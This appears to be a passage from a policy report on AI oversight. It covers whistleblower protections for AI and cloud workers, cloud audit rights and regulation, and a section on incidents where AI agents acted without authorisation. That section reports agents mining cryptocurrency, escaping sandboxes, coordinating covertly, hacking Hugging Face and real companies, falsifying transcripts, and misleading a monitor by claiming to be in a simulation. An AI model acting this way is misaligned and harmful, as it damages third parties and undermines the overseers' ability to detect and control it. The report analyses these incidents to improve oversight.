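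At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of these were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% made their final report to somebody outside the organisation. Whistleblowers faced retaliation in 57–67% of cases, most often harassment or dismissal. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports.

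Only two were certainly outsiders. One, Harry Markopolos, was a financial analyst who inferred from Bernard Madoff's reported returns that Madoff's investment business was a fraud. He probably most resembles a cloud engineer who infers a customer's secret from telemetry. Markopolos warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly for years, but it failed to stop Madoff before the scheme collapsed in 2008.

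Like Grimes's three secrets, the sample includes only successful disclosures, so it can't show how often witnesses stay silent. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by collecting information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but they found little. The sample also can't prove that fear of retaliation silences people, since everyone in it who felt that fear came forward anyway.

Choosing famous whistleblowers probably distorts some of the results. Only 13% sought anonymity, but anonymous people are less likely to appear on lists of famous ones. Retaliation may be overrepresented, because a dismissal makes a better news story. Even an unbiased sample of this size would leave the retaliation rate uncertain, since 17 of 30 cases is consistent with a true rate from about 39% to 73%.

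Other evidence supports some of the findings. Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure that 62% of whistleblowers were insiders, a much smaller majority than in their own sample. A study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers also found that moral motives were common, as they were in at least 87% of the 30 cases.

AIWI's cases are closer to the subject but harder to generalise from. It reviewed more than 70 and published 22, of which six involve named people and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists. The company concerned changed something after each of the six named disclosures. The cases don't show that speaking up usually works, because AIWI selected them and a disclosure with no effect is less likely to become well known. AIWI relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm the details.

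AIWI also concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing public disclosure. The 16 anonymous cases come from about one year, while the six named ones unfolded over several, so the change may well be real, but selected cases can't measure its size. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those companies may have had more problems, their employees may have been more willing to talk to journalists, or journalists may have paid the companies more attention.

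All six named whistleblowers raised concerns about their own employers. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, is the closest to a witness at a cloud company. He warned that Microsoft's image generator, which used an OpenAI model, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he eventually took his concerns to a US regulator and the Senate. But he found the problem by testing the product, as a user could have, not by seeing traces of a customer's workload.

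### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections specifically for AI. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train models above its computing threshold. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

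The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The company can't punish an employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

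Most engineers at an AI developer probably fall outside this definition, and contractors do too. An older section of California's Labor Code protects employees more broadly if they report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a manager. Its wording doesn't require the employer to be the violator, so it could help a cloud engineer in California who reports a customer's crime, but not one who reports a dangerous project that breaks no law.

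Data-centre workers in other states may have less protection. A technician at Abilene works in Texas, whose whistleblower statute covers only public employees. Texas courts also protect private employees dismissed solely for refusing to commit a crime, but that doesn't help someone who reports a customer's crime. Some federal laws protect reports about particular subjects, such as securities fraud, but none covers AI in general.

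The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would partly fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and AIWI still described it as proposed in 2026. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to federal officials, Congress or their own managers. They could report breaches of federal law involving AI, security failures that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill doesn't clearly limit these reports to the employer's own AI systems, so it would probably cover a cloud technician.

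The European Union already has broader protection. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, self-employed workers, trainees and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Most importantly for cloud staff, it covers breaches in "another organisation" that the person has had contact with through work, which includes cloud customers.

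| Person reporting | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most other engineers at the developer | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor at the developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud technician reporting a customer | No | Probably | Yes |

The EU column applies only to reports of a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. Training a dangerous model isn't necessarily such a breach, since many of the AI Act's duties concern models that a company puts on the EU market. The directive also operates through national laws, so in practice it mainly helps people working in Europe, while most AI computing power is in the United States.

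SB 53 would not cover the technician even if she worked for a hyperscaler that trains its own large models. A Google employee responsible for safety risks can use the law to report a danger in Google's development of Gemini. But the law refers to the developer's own activities, so a danger in Anthropic's workload on Google's machines would not normally count. A Google technician is also unlikely to meet the definition of a covered employee.

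None of these laws makes it simple to go to a journalist, which is how all 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases became public. SB 53 doesn't list the press among the protected recipients. The EU directive protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

### Confidentiality and a customer's workload

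A cloud technician usually owes confidentiality to her employer, which owes it to the customer. Even without a lawsuit, ignoring such duties can be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. AIWI reports that this put shares worth about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. A contractor's technician would rarely have that much to lose, but might have less in savings and no access to the company's lawyers.

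The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. However, the Act doesn't forbid employers to dismiss people who make such disclosures, and it doesn't cover disclosures about dangerous activity that breaks no law.

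Another statute, the Stored Communications Act, restricts when a cloud provider can reveal the contents of customers' communications. The provider may give them to the police if it came across them by accident and they appear to concern a crime. It may also give them to a government body in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. These exceptions allow the provider to report but don't require it to, and they don't clearly authorise a technician to report against her manager's instructions.

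In the earlier example, a customer carelessly sent a technician a file of attack code aimed at hospitals. Her employer could probably lawfully report this to the police. If it refused, she could tell them herself in confidence, with some protection against a trade-secret claim, but a private employer in Texas might still be able to fire her. If she had instead found signs that the customer was training a model to design viruses, she might not be able to name any law the customer had broken.

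In the EU, workers aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a covered breach. This protection doesn't extend to committing a separate crime to get the evidence, such as hacking into the customer's files. The more effectively a provider locks its own staff out of those files, the more likely it is that a technician who suspects a breach will have only billing records and power readings as evidence.

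Some workers might also be able to report to the SEC, whose rules forbid anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it. Anthropic and the hyperscalers have publicly traded shares, so if one of them lied to investors about a serious danger, a technician could report the lie. If the report led to sanctions of more than $1 million, she could receive 10–30% of the money collected. This route would not cover a criminal group that rents eight GPUs, because the group has no investors to deceive.

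An agency also needs enough staff to read the tips it receives. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. They cite a team of 30 to 50 employees who sift the tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee that year. An office that received technical reports about AI workloads would need staff who could tell a disguised training run from an ordinary one.

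Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, accept anonymous reports and help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. A cloud technician might need this help more than a safety researcher, who may have seen the model's test results. The technician may know only that a customer who claims to be simulating molecules seems to be training an AI model.

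## Who noticed when AI systems acted without authorisation

An AI agent is a model that runs programs and uses other software to carry out a task. When an agent does something nobody permitted, its developer usually has a record of every command it gave, and often of the reasoning it wrote down first. Companies disclosed three sets of such incidents between December 2025 and July 2026. In all three, the developer had the evidence in its files before anyone there understood it.

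### A firewall alert at Alibaba

ROME is an open-source programming agent that a team at Alibaba trained by having it attempt tasks inside sandboxes and rewarding successful attempts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper, reports that a burst of security alerts led to an urgent meeting early one morning. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

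The developers first suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They then found in the logs that the agent itself had diverted GPUs to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside address, although no task called for either.

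The cloud provider's automated system raised the alert, and the developers worked out what it meant. The firewall could detect the traffic but not its cause. The developers had logs that showed the cause, but they had seen no reason to search them in the measurements they normally watched during training.

This case is good evidence that a provider can notice an AI system misbehaving without reading any of the customer's data. But the provider and the developers belong to the same group of companies, and the developers wanted the mining to stop. A customer who was mining on purpose could have ignored the same alert. Mining also produces familiar network traffic, and the firewall might have missed a less recognisable use of the GPUs.

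### Warnings inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models ran in sandboxes that should have had no internet access. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the sandboxes through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face in search of material about the test.

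The agents worked together by leaving messages for one another on the package server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the server this way and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives these dates:

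| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After the package server crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
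| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

The earlier observers had access to the evidence and recognised that something was wrong, but they failed to judge how serious it was or to get the information to people who would stop the test. On 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in the hours between the alert and the shutdown.

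OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. A page would have helped only if staff had acted on it. Two weeks before the breach, on-call staff had let the test continue after an alert.

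### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the connection

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion into its own systems. The agents first extracted secrets from its servers on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so detection probably took about two days. The company uses AI models to sort through its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

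Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models had carried out the attack.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Its investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, so they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI made the connection.

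The August report shows that the alert on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended, concerned attacks on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI did not connect these attacks to the intrusion until the next day. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which could give the impression that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

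### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

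In all three incidents, Claude was taking a hacking test that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The third broke into a company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

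Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed. Anthropic's closing summary supports this, but its detailed account supports it only for the two organisations Anthropic had reached when it published. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so it could hardly have known what that organisation had detected.

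The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In a September follow-up, Anthropic explained that the incident was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from tests that also had internet access. It found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, which was due to carry out an independent investigation. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped to expose a problem before the review started.

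Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but weak evidence that no more exist. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

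### The cases side by side

| Case | First trace | First observer | Delay | Who understood it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Network traffic from training servers | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not published | The developers | The developers |
| OpenAI's agents inside OpenAI | Files on the package server, from April | An OpenAI team, in late May | About eight weeks from first sighting to understanding | OpenAI | OpenAI |
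| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Activity on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | Hugging Face | About two days to detect, nine to identify the source | Hugging Face and OpenAI together | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Test transcripts, from April | Anthropic, except for one malicious package | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Test transcripts, January | Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic | Anthropic |

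The exception is the package that Claude published on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automated security system removed it after about an hour. But the system screens for harmful software, and removing the package did not lead anyone to the AI model that had written it.

### What each party contributed

Alibaba Cloud, through its firewall, is the only cloud provider known to have raised the alarm in these cases. OpenAI's agents took over machines in OpenAI's public cloud environment and, for several days, ran commands in someone else's program hosted on the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's report does not credit any cloud provider with an alert. Modal confirmed that the barriers between its customers had held, so it may have had little reason to notice the attack, which probably looked like a customer's program running commands in that customer's own space.

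The developers contributed most of the explanation, because only they had the transcripts, but they weren't checking enough transcripts. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

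A model's account of its own actions can mislead even a monitor that reads everything. Anthropic tested new monitors on the old incidents and found that one type would have missed the malicious package, because it accepted Claude's repeated claims to be in a simulation. Firewalls and victims respond to what the agent does to a network, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead them in the same way.

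Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew about the open connection until Anthropic's search. A testing partner should be a useful independent observer, since it sees the test but does not own the model. Irregular had built the environment and, like Anthropic, could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did better, reporting in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, although the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

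Victims can be independent witnesses, because an attack leaves traces on their own systems. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to the police. But the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords and unprotected entry points. An organisation with such weak defences is probably also less likely to notice an intruder.

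Even Hugging Face needed some luck to understand the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on the hosted program they had taken over. It managed to retrieve the logs while stopping the intrusion. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, so it didn't have to depend on a large AI company.

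OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search records it already had. The transcript of the earliest incident had gone unnoticed since January, but Anthropic found the first three incidents within three days of the disclosure. This is one advantage of having several developers. They can't see one another's workloads, but when one publicly admits a problem, the others learn what to look for. This only works if the first company decides to publish. OpenAI had a strong reason to, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and knew who was responsible by 20 July.

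Some of the AI agents also recognised that something was wrong. Several of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and a few objected on the message board. Anthropic's internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. None of this seems to have alerted the staff. An agent that refuses to take part can observe the others' behaviour directly, but it needs a way to tell a human and training that makes it likely to do so.

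### How much these cases can prove

Three disclosures are too few to estimate how often each kind of observer notices. If unrelated cloud providers raised the first alarm in 40% of all such incidents, three incidents chosen at random would still include no such alarm about 22% of the time, and these three weren't chosen at random. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

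Most of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible, and their accounts have changed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

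Outside investigators have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, though METR found that the unexplained removals didn't affect its conclusions. The team also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but the falsification makes it harder to treat a transcript as a complete account of what an agent did.

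METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier events during training. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of which employees saw the warning signs in May and June and why they did not stop the tests.

All these companies eventually chose to publish. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its role, Hugging Face would still have known about the attack and had the address of OpenAI's server. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so if Anthropic had stayed silent, they might never have learned that an AI model had broken into their systems.

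## Whether audit rights can check the providers

An audit right is a contractual or legal power to inspect another party's records, systems or premises. It matters most when a company, unlike the ones in these incidents, would rather keep quiet. Cloud providers may use audit rights to inspect their customers, and customers, governments or researchers may want to use them to inspect the providers.

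### Why a provider might not look

Cloud providers earn more when their customers use more computing power, and some providers depend heavily on one buyer. In *Cloudbusting*, a policy paper on trust in cloud computing, Brackett (2025) reports that Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If CoreWeave had suspected Microsoft of dangerous AI activity that year, suspending the account could have ruined CoreWeave. A hyperscaler, by contrast, would lose almost no revenue by suspending a small customer it suspected.

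Providers also sell confidentiality, and one that read a customer's files on suspicion alone would alarm its other customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study of proposals to make cloud companies report on AI workloads, compares the terms of the three largest providers. Amazon and Microsoft keep their staff out of customers' content by default. Google's terms are looser because they let it process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

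Legal liability can discourage looking too. US law obliges online platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but not to search for it. A platform can therefore avoid having anything to report by never looking, and a provider could do the same under any AI rule that covered only what it already knows. But the risk of scandal gives platforms a reason to search. Lu recounts that a court accepted Microsoft's statement that such material could badly damage its reputation, and treated this as a genuine business reason for scanning.

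When a provider owns shares in its customer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, a scandal at the customer would reduce both the provider's cloud revenue and the value of its stake. We expect a provider to investigate most readily when the customer is small and the conduct is embarrassing. In 2025, Microsoft had to decide how far to investigate a government customer whose files it had promised not to read.

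### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025, after employees and the public raised concerns about press reports, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a review of how the Israeli military used its Azure cloud and AI services. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used the technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied.

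On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) puts the alleged scale at millions of calls a day. On 15 August, Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would investigate with help from technical consultants. On 25 September, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry.

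Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had never opened the ministry's files. Information in those records about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

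Microsoft presumably had most of these storage records before the story appeared. But a large amount of storage in the Netherlands could hold anything from old emails to medical scans, and the records became evidence only after somebody alleged what was stored there. The earlier review of a broad concern had found nothing, but the later one checked a precise allegation, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after the story. *The Guardian*'s sources helped Microsoft, which had the records to support the allegation and the power to withdraw the services, recognise the problem.

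In this case, Microsoft publicly withdrew services from a government ministry, which is some evidence that a provider won't always protect a valuable customer. But it did so after the story was public, and we can't tell what it would have done if it had received the same information in a private tip.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Press reports suggested that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, Microsoft ended its own involvement but not the surveillance, and the only company that had investigated could no longer observe it. A customer has fewer alternatives when there are fewer providers, but it can still move if any one of them will accept it.

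The public has little to go on besides Microsoft's summary. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel. In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to release its findings, shortly before reports that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business.

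Microsoft has since given employees an anonymous way to raise concerns about how customers use its technology, and is tightening its checks before it signs national-security contracts. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. The review may mean that some local staff knew things that a foreign government's secrecy rules stopped them from telling head office, though Microsoft has not said so.

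### Four different rights

People sometimes talk about auditing the cloud as if it were one power. There are at least four, and they send information to different people:

| Right | What it can reveal | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer audits its provider | How the provider protects that customer's data | The customer |
| A provider inspects a customer | Identity, bills and telemetry; files only in narrow circumstances | The provider |
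| A regulator inspects a provider or customer | Whatever the law covers, possibly including premises and internal records | The government, usually in confidence |
| Independent researchers get access | Whatever the company or the law lets them see | The researchers, and the public if they may publish |

A customer's audit right protects the customer. A cloud provider with a million customers can't let each of them inspect its data centres, so most rely on a report from a firm that the provider hired. If a large bank does send its own auditors, they can check the locks, the backups and the records of who worked on the bank's servers. But they have no right to enter the next hall, even if the provider is secretly training a dangerous model there. They would also be likely to miss misuse of the servers by the bank's own staff, because they are there to check the provider.

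A provider usually has some right to investigate its customers. Amazon's acceptable use policy lets it investigate any suspected violation, according to Lu. But Amazon first needs grounds for suspicion, and it has built its servers so that its staff cannot read customers' memory. That leaves it with business records, which are roughly what Microsoft used. The provider can keep its conclusions to itself unless a law requires it to report them.

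Only a regulator can force an unwilling provider to open its records, so a regulator's inspection is the only one of the four that could reliably uncover training that a data centre's owner is hiding. But regulators tend to keep their findings confidential to protect business secrets, so the public depends on the regulator to act.

Independent researchers are the most likely to publish, but they have the weakest right to enter. OpenAI invited METR's investigators and chose which dates they could examine. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but that right does not cover a cloud company's records of its customers' workloads. No country seems to have created an equivalent right for AI data centres.

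### American rules on cloud customers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest to giving the US government regular information about large AI workloads. Besides making developers report their largest training runs, it told cloud companies to alert the government when foreign customers trained models that could help with malicious activity. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into effect. Lu sets out what a provider would have had to report:

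- that the training run had taken place
- the customer's name and address
- how the customer paid, and where the money came from
- the customer's email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses

The proposal covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights and capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or online deception. It left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to judge those capabilities. Providers already collect most of the information in the list, but they usually know too little about a customer's model to judge what it can do.

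President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule was also based on an order from Trump's first term, which had told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The identity checks therefore still had a legal basis, but the department does not seem to have issued a final rule. As of late 2026, no general federal rule appears to require an American cloud company to find out who is behind a foreign customer's account, or to report what that customer trains.

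Congress has approached the subject through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. A Chinese company can often still rent the same chips in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote use of controlled chips. It does not seem to have become law. If it did, providers would have to check who their customers were to know which ones needed a licence, but the bill would not introduce inspections of data centres.

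California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers and required developers to hire outside auditors. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53, which the state enacted a year later, contains neither requirement.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can do three main things:

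- It can demand documents and information from the model's developer.
- It can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts for this and ask for technical access, including to source code.
- It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation with access to source code could reveal much more than telemetry.

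The Commission's audit powers under the EU AI Act are directed at developers. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, which excludes a cloud company that only rents out machines. The Commission can question OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra, but the articles on general-purpose models give it no clear right to ask Oracle for the power readings from Abilene, or to enter the data center and compare them with what OpenAI reported.

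The Commission also has to know that a model exists before it can ask for access. A developer must notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission relies on the developer to do so, even when the developer owns its data centres and no outside company could contradict it.

### Inspecting the banks' suppliers

European bank regulators can supervise cloud companies directly, a kind of power that AI regulators lack. It comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running when their technology fails. DORA extends to cloud companies because so many of these firms use the same few.

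The EU's three financial regulators, for banking, insurance and markets, first had to work out which suppliers mattered. Every financial firm has to keep a register of its technology contracts. EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the regulators collected data from the firms, then looked at how many firms relied on each supplier, how hard the supplier would be to replace, and how much damage its failure would do.

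On 18 November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical technology providers for the finance industry. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. According to a summary by the law firm PwC Legal, the list also includes consultancies, telecoms companies and owners of data-centre buildings such as Equinix, but no specialist AI developers.

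According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Banking Authority became the lead overseer for all 19 companies. The three authorities set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025, drafted plans for 2026 and prepared to charge the companies fees to pay for the work.

Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand records, copy files, interview staff and enter offices and operations centres. It normally gives notice of a visit, but need not if notice would defeat the purpose. If a company refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The overseer's recommendations are not binding, but if a company ignores them, national regulators can as a last resort make banks stop using its services. DORA also requires banks' contracts for important services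 to give audit rights to the banks and their regulators.

These powers are weaker outside Europe. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited, even though the list includes some companies' EU subsidiaries. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the site serves European financial firms, the company consents, and the local authorities do not object. A European inspector probably could not enter the Abilene site to look at a training run.

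DORA has produced data about failures but not yet much about what inspectors can find. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law, and about a third affected more than one country. Almost a third began with a failure at another company, such as a technology supplier, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026). The financial firms reported these incidents themselves, and the regulators do not seem to have published any findings from inspections of the 19 companies.

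This is unsurprising, because the examination teams are only about a year old. So DORA is good evidence that governments can set up direct oversight of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't yet show that inspectors can discover something those companies want to hide. Inspectors checking whether a bank's payments would survive a power cut also have no reason to ask what is being trained on the provider's other clusters.

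Officials who met in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that financial regulators' direct supervision could extend to specialist AI developers as financial firms grow more dependent on them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). If that happens, bank regulators could gain a right to enter an AI company's offices that the AI Act's enforcers do not clearly have.

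The registers may be the most useful part for an AI regulator to copy. If every large developer had to list its compute providers and how much it rented from each, a regulator could add up the compute used in a training run split among three clouds without asking the clouds to share records with one another. A company hiding a training run would leave rentals off its list, but the regulator could compare the list with the providers' bills.

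### What banks and child-abuse reporting can teach

Lu describes know-your-customer rules that require a bank to check each customer's identity, assess how risky the customer is, look harder at the risky ones, watch transactions and report anything suspicious. A cloud company could follow the same steps. Lu lists front companies, stolen identity documents and bought accounts as ways around such checks.

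The comparison with banks is weaker for monitoring transactions. A bank can see money moving between accounts, which is what its regulator cares about, but a cloud company ordinarily can't see what a customer's model is for. Customer checks would therefore do more to catch front companies than to expose a genuine company training something dangerous.

The law on child sexual abuse material is a closer comparison, because it already applies to cloud companies. Many platforms voluntarily compare the hash of each file with those of known illegal images. This works because the image is illegal and somebody has usually seen it before. A dangerous training run is new each time, so there is no list to compare it with. A list of hashes might help a provider find stolen copies of a model's weights, though a thief could evade it by changing a single weight.

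The precedent supports a duty to report much more strongly than a duty to search, and the constitutional problems start with the duty to search.

### Twenty clusters out of a hundred

An inspector can rarely examine everything. Suppose a provider has 100 large clusters, two of them are running undeclared training, and an inspector visits 20 at random. The chance that she misses both is 80/100 × 79/99, or about 64%, so she has a 36% chance of visiting at least one. To raise that to about 90%, she would have to visit 68 clusters.

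Small changes in the arrangements make a large difference:

| Arrangement | Chance of exposing at least one violator |
|---|---|
| 20 random clusters, no warning, every violation recognised | 36% |
| The same, but the inspector recognises only half the violations she visits | 19% |
| The same as the first row, but warning lets violators hide three times out of four | 10% |
| The provider chooses the 20 clusters | Possibly 0% |
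| The same as the first row, but the auditor leaves out four findings in ten | 22% |
| Billing records first narrow the search to 40 clusters, including both violators | 76% |
| 20 random clusters every year for five years, no warning | 89% |

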